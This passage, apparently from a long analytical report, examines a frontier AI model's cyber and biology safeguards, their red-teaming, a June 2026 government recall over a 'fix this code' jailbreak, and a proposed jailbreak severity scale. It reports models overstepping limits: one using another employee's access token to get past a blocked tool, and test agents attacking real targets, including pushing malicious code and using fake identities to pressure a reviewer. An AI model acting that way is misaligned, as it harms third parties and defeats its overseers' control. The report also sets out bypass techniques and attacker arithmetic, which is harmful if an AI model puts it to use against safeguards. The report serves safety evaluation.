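
The gap will also matter less once rivals release equally capable models with fewer safeguards. The publicly available GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 flags on ExploitBench, so at launch the public had no obvious substitute for Mythos 5 among the models compared. But Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

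### What happens before the flag

On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. The total of 410 is consistent with five attempts at each of 41 bugs in each of two versions of the test, one of which urges the model to continue if it stops early.

Fable 5 had its full capabilities in the turns before a classifier flagged the episode. It probably spent many of those turns reading the source code and the patch, building the program and trying inputs, all of which are also part of ordinary debugging. It could have captured some of the easier flags, but Anthropic did not report how many. It could also have worked out why the bug is exploitable and written that down, which the captured flags would not show. Because 27 turns is an average, some episodes may have run much longer before being flagged.

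In its launch announcement, Anthropic published a chart of cyber tests and wrote that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making "any progress" on the tasks. For this chart, Anthropic blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. According to the caption, nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The chart therefore shows what happens when someone openly asks for help with an attack, which an attacker who knows about the classifiers would be unlikely to do.

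### An estimate of the remaining capability

The ExploitBench figures allow a rough estimate of what the guarded configuration can do. If a flagged episode ends with Opus 4.8's score and a missed one ends with Mythos 5's, then

remaining capability = fallback capability + miss rate × gap

= 5.56 + (3/410) × 5.19 ≈ 5.60 flags.

On this estimate, the safeguards remove more than 99% of the gap. The 3 misses in 410 add only 0.04 flags, and a different sample of episodes would probably not change the estimate much. The true miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.15% to 2.1%, which would put the estimate between 5.57 and 5.67.

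The estimate is much more sensitive to the 27 turns before the flag. Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 in episodes it worked on alone from the beginning. If it takes over from Fable 5, the conversation may already contain a stronger model's analysis of the bug. If that analysis added one flag to Opus 4.8's average score, the estimate would rise to about 6.59, an increase about 26 times as large as the one from the missed episodes. Anthropic could measure this effect by letting Opus 4.8 finish the flagged episodes and scoring the results.

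An average is also the wrong measure for an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 3/410 chance of getting past the safeguards. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts would get past is then

1 − (407/410)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 52%.

The plausible range for the miss rate gives estimates from about 14% to nearly 90%. Real attempts are not independent, and the three missed episodes may not have been dangerous, since the model might have stopped early or done little that looked like an attack. Getting past the safeguards also doesn't guarantee a working exploit. But a real attacker would learn from each block and change the next attempt, which the model in ExploitBench had no reason to do.

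This is why detection and bans matter even when the classifiers miss so little. On average, 100 such attempts would trigger more than 99 flags. If a developer closed an account after five flagged episodes, each account would have about a 3.6% chance of getting an attempt through first, and an attacker would need about 28 accounts on average to succeed once. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. An attacker can also split the work across several requests or models, which a miss rate for single episodes does not capture.

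### The launch robustness tests

In Anthropic's other tests, people and programs tried to defeat the cyber safeguards. Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The tasks included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

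Most of the outside testers worked on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, and later some steps of longer attacks, but not reliably a complete one |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
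| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five more looking for a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The cyber classifiers | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
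| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No tasks completed, though blocking of borderline requests was inconsistent |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Harmful single questions, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak by launch, although AISI was still testing. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of its bug bounty. Participants spent nearly all of those hours attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The two models used the same second-stage classifier but different probes, and Fable 5's probe could be better or worse than the one the public attacked. The bounty's evidence on Fable 5 itself is 2,000 submissions from a small group of verified participants over a short period.

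The bounty also made attacks harder by giving participants no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker did not have this limit and could start again after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic played down the 5% because the tasks were simple and some had legitimate uses.

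Fallback to Opus 4.8 has limits as well as benefits. The same attacker completed more than half of the tasks on Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request. A determined user of Fable 5 could therefore probably still get help from Opus with many simple offensive tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 adds no uplift over Opus 4.8, but it means that users can do harm with simple tools without Fable 5.

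Results for single questions differed sharply between testers. The unnamed partner got no harmful answers with 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI needed only a few hours to develop one that worked. Developers can train classifiers on public jailbreaks, so the partner's result is weak evidence about new ones. The bounty averaged about 500 hours per successful jailbreak, but its participants were a large crowd of mixed ability, so that average is also weak evidence about experts. AISI warned against treating its own time as a measure of how robust the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

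The result most relevant to the gap between the models comes from Trajectory Labs, which got past the safeguards on a Firefox exploit, the kind of task where Mythos 5 is furthest ahead. Opus 4.8 produced the exploit, so the test does not show that the same approach would have worked on Fable 5. If it did, the attacker would have the help of a model that succeeds on 88.4% of attempts instead of 8.8%.

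Five days of expert work is about what Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand. Whether this is long enough depends on how soon an attacker uses the jailbreak. The example safety case for biological misuse assumed the developer would have a month to respond, but a hacker may act sooner. Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. That would limit the number of victims, though the first might still be harmed before Anthropic could respond.

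### Biology: two thresholds

Anthropic's rules for chemical and biological weapons have two capability thresholds. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and resembles the threshold behind the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need.

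Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had many earlier models, and judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic still thought that, without safeguards, the model could speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

Most of the evidence came from small exercises. In the most striking one, six biologists used the final Mythos 5 for a legitimate task, designing a defence against an imaginary new strain of a rice disease. Each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days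 without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how large that advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if all six had been equally good, two generalist teams would still have come first and second one time in five. The graders' estimate of the time saved is a guess, because no team did the work without the model.

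Another exercise, which used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, resembled the threat more closely. Five teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models, planned a catastrophic attack on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work. All five chose the same broad class of agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a similar exercise on new chemical agents, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported a significant benefit from the model, but with three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad participant could greatly affect the result.

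Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model was good at combining published knowledge, but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but carried out the plan anyway, and its first plans tended to be so optimistic that reviewers had to make it revise them. Some of its other errors, such as invented citations, might become rarer with better prompting, so Anthropic's tests may understate what a skilled team could achieve with the model.

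The harm is even less certain than the capability, because Anthropic did not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory and so could not say whether they would work. A plan that reviewers rate highly can still fail because of a contaminated culture or an error in a calculation, and the model made errors of this kind. These exercises measure how good a plan looks to experts, and the chance that a team could carry it out might be far lower.

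### What the biology safeguards change

Fable 5's narrow classifiers for weapons questions are aimed at CB-1, and its broader ones, which send most biology questions to Opus 4.8, are aimed at CB-2. Based on its assessment of the threat, Anthropic judged that the new safeguards significantly reduce the CB-2 risk compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. In the launch robustness tests, 407 of 410 episodes were flagged, but those tests concerned cyber tasks. There is no comparable figure for biology, because the human trials used a model without safeguards.

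Some of the automated tests allow a comparison with the fallback model, Opus 4.8. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, and human experts averaged 0.221. Opus 4.8's score was therefore 84% of Mythos 5's and more than twice the experts' average. Switching models removes little of this knowledge, so the weapons classifiers are still needed to prevent its misuse.

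The two models differ more in scientific judgement. In the test of virus shells for gene therapy, Anthropic gave the models training data that could mislead them. Opus 4.8 did worse with the data than without it, while Mythos 5's results stayed stable. This resembles the pattern in cybersecurity, where the models performed similarly on an early step but very differently on the work that follows. However, the test covered only one narrow task and used viruses that do not cause disease.

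Another reason the safeguards fit CB-1 better than CB-2 is that a novice has to use the model through Anthropic's products, where the classifiers are. A state or another well-resourced group, the kind of attacker CB-2 is about, might instead steal the weights and run them without classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged this risk but said it did not consider it higher than for other models on the market. That comparison does not show that theft is unlikely.

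An invented example shows how theft limits what better classifiers can achieve. Suppose a determined state has a 20% chance of stealing the weights and, if it fails, a 1% chance of getting the same help past the classifiers. Its total chance is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 20.8%. Making the classifiers ten times better would reduce this only to about 20.1%, but halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 10.9%. For this attacker, the developer should work on securing the weights next.

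Restricting a model's release does not remove the risk of theft, which comes from having trained and stored the model. A thief would get the same weights whether Anthropic had released the model to the public as Fable 5, only to partners as Mythos 5, or not at all. Anthropic rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

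### Alignment risk

Alignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people it works for, without anyone trying to misuse it. The classifiers were not designed to prevent this. They screen for subjects such as hacking and biology, but a model can act against those intentions during an ordinary office task.

In one of Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. It found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using the token was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. A classifier for cyberattacks might not flag this, because the task itself was harmless. Overall, Anthropic found Mythos 5 about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview.

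Outside the subjects that the classifiers cover, the safeguards changed little. On a broad set of harmful requests through the API, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app made a much larger difference in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of these conversations with the instructions and 58% through the API without them. The sample was small, but the gap is well outside the reported margins of error. A company that builds on the API without such instructions therefore offers a riskier configuration, even with the same classifiers.

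Because of fallback, Fable 5's behaviour is a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, in proportions that depend on the work. Most sessions have no fallback, so the user gets only the stronger model, Mythos 5. In an additional audit, Anthropic ran about 440 investigations that tried to elicit misuse from Fable 5 with its safeguards on. More than half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards.

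That audit did not cover misaligned actions that the model takes on its own initiative, for which Anthropic relied on separate tests of each model. If the two models are about equally well aligned, a mixture of them should be too, unless the switch itself causes problems. A model that takes over partway through a task has to continue from another model's decisions, including any bad ones. AISI found that Mythos 5 never started research sabotage unprompted, but was more likely than earlier models to continue sabotage that a test presented as already under way. In Fable 5 the switch normally goes the other way, from the stronger model to Opus 4.8, so this result is only a reason to test the switch.

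For cyber misuse, the guarded configuration is the safer one to give any particular user. Alignment risk also depends on how many organisations use a model and what they use it for, and a public release increases the number of organisations and widens the range of uses. Anthropic considered two ways Fable 5 could cause serious harm that it had not needed to consider for the restricted Mythos Preview. The model could undermine research at another AI company, or undermine decisions in a major government by influencing what officials read or by exploiting weaknesses in important systems.

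Anthropic considered both unlikely, mainly because it had found no sign that the model had consistent goals that would lead it to do such things. It also expected governments to adopt AI cautiously. For rival AI companies, it cited its terms of service and the classifier for frontier model development, which gives those companies less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. This safeguard against misuse also reduces alignment risk, because it keeps the model out of settings where a misaligned action could do the most damage.

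Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak protection in both cases because it can see much less of what its models do at other organisations than inside the company. It left its overall risk rating unchanged at very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It also could not rule out that an outsider had planted a hidden behaviour by tampering with training data. It had seen no successful attack of this kind, but it has little view of how governments use its models, so it could not test them under conditions realistic enough to be confident of finding one.

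## The June 2026 recall and the grading of jailbreaks

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, no outside tester had found a universal jailbreak. Three days later, a US government order over a much narrower bypass led Anthropic to take the model offline. The report describing the bypass circulated privately, so most of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic, officials who spoke to journalists, and one outside expert whom Anthropic asked to read the report.

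### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that officials did not object. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

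Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to want the release to succeed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Amazon did not confirm the testing and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. But Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, which relayed Politico's report, said it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative.

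Accounts of the next day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

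David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on Saturday. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. If so, the government was reacting partly to Anthropic's behavior that day, and technical tests of the bypass can't determine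 whether that reaction was fair.

The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a bypass because their cyber safeguards were already lifted. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may explain why the order included it. Semafor could not establish how the White House learned of this or which group was involved. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware reported an earlier breach in April, when outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach.

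### The legal basis and the return

The directive relied on an untested reading of export law. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mainly doubts that a user who receives an answer from a model has received the model. US rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question never gets its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival might distil the model from enough answers. However, the essay points out that the same rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

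The Commerce Department had also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to all foreign nationals. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5. The government could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but for Fable 5 it had to rely on the classifiers. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June,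 and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the report, runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with published flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to "review the code for security issues". It refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

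Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and should not count as a bypass. More than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*, though she acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Her account is the most detailed from outside the companies and the government, but it is the view of one reader whom Anthropic chose. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

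Anthropic's account became slightly less reassuring over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the day of the order, described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. These descriptions are closer than they sound, because a script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the flaw in the old version of the program to show that the new version no longer has it, and triggering the flaw is already part of a demonstration exploit.

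If Fable 5 will not list the flaws in a file but will rewrite the faulty lines, anyone can compare the two versions and see where the flaws were. The government had a reasonable case for calling this a bypass, since rewording the request got the researchers something close to what the system had just refused to give. Moussouris also had a reasonable case that a model that cannot repair flaws is of little use to defenders.

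### What the weaker models' results show

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Fox Business reported that the bypass had opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic claimed that much when describing the researchers' report. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the bypass mattered because of the model behind the safeguards, regardless of what the researchers extracted.

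Anthropic replied by running the report's tasks on weaker models. It said Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

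If the tests are accurate, the bypass added almost no uplift for these particular outputs, because an attacker could have gotten them from a model that was already available. The tests are much weaker evidence of how robust the safeguards are, because the tasks were too easy to reveal a serious failure. Haiku 4.5 can do the exploit task, so a version of Fable 5 held to Haiku's level and a version with all of Mythos 5's abilities unlocked would both pass it.

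A harder test could tell these cases apart. Suppose testers collect 100 flaws, of which Mythos 5 finds 60 and Opus 4.8 finds 5. They then give Fable 5 the same code and ask it to "fix this code". If it repairs about 5 of the flaws, the technique gives an attacker no more help than the fallback model would. If it repairs about 60, the technique gives an attacker most of the restricted capability. Anthropic's account of its tests covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, on which the weaker models also succeeded.

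The government's inference also has a gap, because getting past the classifiers on one kind of request does not show that they would fail on ransomware or on a chain of exploits. The UK AI Security Institute had already found some narrow bypasses before the launch. In its statement on the order, Anthropic argued that recalling models over bypasses like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. That is a strong objection to treating any bypass as grounds for a recall, but it does not help establish how serious this one was.

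### The repaired classifier

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording.

A high figure is plausible, because Anthropic already knew the technique, and its 2025 experiment had shown that retraining works well against known methods. The result for "fix this code" does not apply to every other request that leads a model to repair a flaw. For example, someone could ask for the code in a more secure programming language, which Anthropic lists among the uses it does not mean to block.

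Anthropic gave no rate for the extra false positives that the new classifier causes in routine coding and debugging, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the classifier's benefit. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and these false positives affect the work she had in mind.

Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so falling back to it does almost nothing for security unless its own safeguards also stop these tasks. The block still hurts users whenever Fable 5 would have written a better repair. The classifier is therefore worth having mainly if the technique could also have led Fable 5 to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, a possibility that the tests on weaker models left open. Anthropic also had a practical reason to build the classifier, because Sacks had said that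 the administration wanted to lift the order once the company had patched the jailbreak.

The only outside assessment of the repair came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, experts in the department that issued the order thought well of the old safeguards, which the bypass had defeated. But the description is Anthropic's, and it includes no attack success rates or hours of effort. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its announcement.

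### The safety margin and four kinds of cyber use

Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case, within the safety margin of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Because of the margin, jailbreaks differ in severity. A minor jailbreak gets answers only inside the margin, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. On 30 June, Anthropic classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor.

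After the model's return, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block requests until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
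| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow requests, and count any block as a false positive |

Prohibited activities can have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading security software to test whether their own systems would detect it. Anthropic blocks such requests because it judges that attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. High-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, is routine for security professionals, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission.

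Anthropic puts finding a vulnerability in the high-risk category if other widely available models could not find it, and in the low-risk category if they could. It wants to allow most of this work because the security community has long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It blocks automated exploit writing more strictly, partly because attackers can build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

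This makes "fix this code" very hard to classify. Repairing a simple flaw is benign, but the same request could lead the model to a flaw that only a top expert would otherwise find, which is high-risk. Because the difference is in the code, a classifier that applied the policy exactly would have to judge how difficult each flaw is and which other models could find it. The right answer also changes whenever another developer releases a better model, and Anthropic did narrow its cyber blocks later in the year.

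### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The recall had shown that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Amodei reportedly told officials that this one was narrow, while Sacks considered it serious. In the same publication as the four categories, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it drafted with partners in Project Glasswing. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

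Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools or weaker models | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
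| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to carry out but produces work that impresses professional hackers would score low for ease and high for gain. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because sorting good answers from bad ones takes the expertise the model was supposed to supply.

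If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the evaluators add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was narrow and rarely worked, or because nobody could fix the jailbreak soon.

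Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would score zero for capability gain and therefore be rated CJS-0. It would get full marks for discoverability, since news sites around the world printed the prompt, but this would not change the rating. The rating therefore depends on capability gain, which in turn depends on the flaws that evaluators choose for the test. If the prompt also worked on flaws that no other model could find, the capability gain would be high, and the fact that the technique is already public would add to the severity.

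The rule against lowering a score prevents a developer from explaining away an unwelcome result at the last step, but it does not restrict how the developer scores the axes. A developer that wants a low grade has most to gain from arguing that the capability gain is zero, which was Anthropic's position in June.

Adding the scores also treats the axes as interchangeable. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that gives attackers very little help might score 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three axes. One that gives them an expert's help might score 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 10, so they would start at the same level, although many people repeating a trivial task may do far less damage than a few people with an expert's help. Evaluators could then raise the level of the more dangerous jailbreak but not lower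 that of the trivial one.

### Why severity falls as other tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java logging software. The flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. It became public in December 2021, and companies around the world rushed to fix it.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, they would have gained a way into a huge number of systems whose owners did not know they were exposed. The capability gain would have been large, and the scoring would have gone on to the other axes. If someone used the same jailbreak on the same model today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would get CJS-0.

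The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the jailbreak's severity falls because the scale compares the jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment. Discoverability tends to rise over time as more people learn of a technique. A jailbreak can therefore become more severe as it spreads, then drop to CJS-0 once other tools offer the same help.

A jailbreak's score can fall without the world becoming safer, because the scale measures what the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. If ten models can find a dangerous flaw and one of them has a jailbreak, fixing that jailbreak achieves little because attackers can use the other nine, so the scale correctly gives it a low priority. Developers with weak safeguards can also lower everyone else's scores, because each model they release becomes part of the baseline. Each developer could then truthfully report that jailbreaks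 of its own model add nothing, even though together they have made the capability common. Governments therefore need a separate measure of what attackers can already do.

### Criticisms of the proposal

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, welcomed the idea but compared it with the troubled history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide what to repair first, although a score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine can be reached from the internet. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules with a method that accounts for more of this context.

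The CJS scale has a similar gap, according to the newsletter, because it leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems by itself. Anthropic could answer that the scale measures help for attackers, who will choose whichever access suits them. This is a good answer for an attacker who opens an account to write an exploit, but it is weaker for one who hides instructions in a document that another company's agent will read, since the damage then depends on what that agent has permission to do.

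The newsletter also objects to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, and favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its writer is a founding member of the scoring project and so has an interest in its success, but the objection fits the events of June. While its most valuable product was offline, Anthropic chose the weaker models for its comparison, ran the tests and reported the results.

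The newsletter argues that developers will always need some way of ranking jailbreaks. It cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof supports Anthropic's claim that perfect robustness is out of reach. It does not show how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt or how much harm the answer would do, both of which a severity score has to estimate.

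Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. It said it would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, and would start on temporary fixes as soon as it confirmed one of the most severe kind. It also set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards so that officials could test both before release. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first.

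## Tests run with the safeguards switched off, July to September 2026

When a classifier blocks an answer, testers can't tell whether the model could have given it. A developer needs to know this to decide which safeguards the model requires, and to judge what someone would gain by stealing the weights or finding a good jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar reason for running a cyber test without its production classifiers, saying it wanted to estimate its models' maximum capabilities.

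Anyone who tests a model with its safeguards switched off is using the unguarded configuration. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models in their cyber tests had attacked real people or organisations, which none of the testers had intended.

### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, a new one and one it already used. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a hacking challenge on one of them. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices had been common practice in such tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

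AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing the code. The reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

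| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 exceeded its task in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

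The test also gave the agents unusual reasons to look for other ways to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, but some agents went beyond the task even when they had the information they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or attack systems on the internet.

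AISI could not determine when the agents recognised that their targets were real. It still considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

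### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

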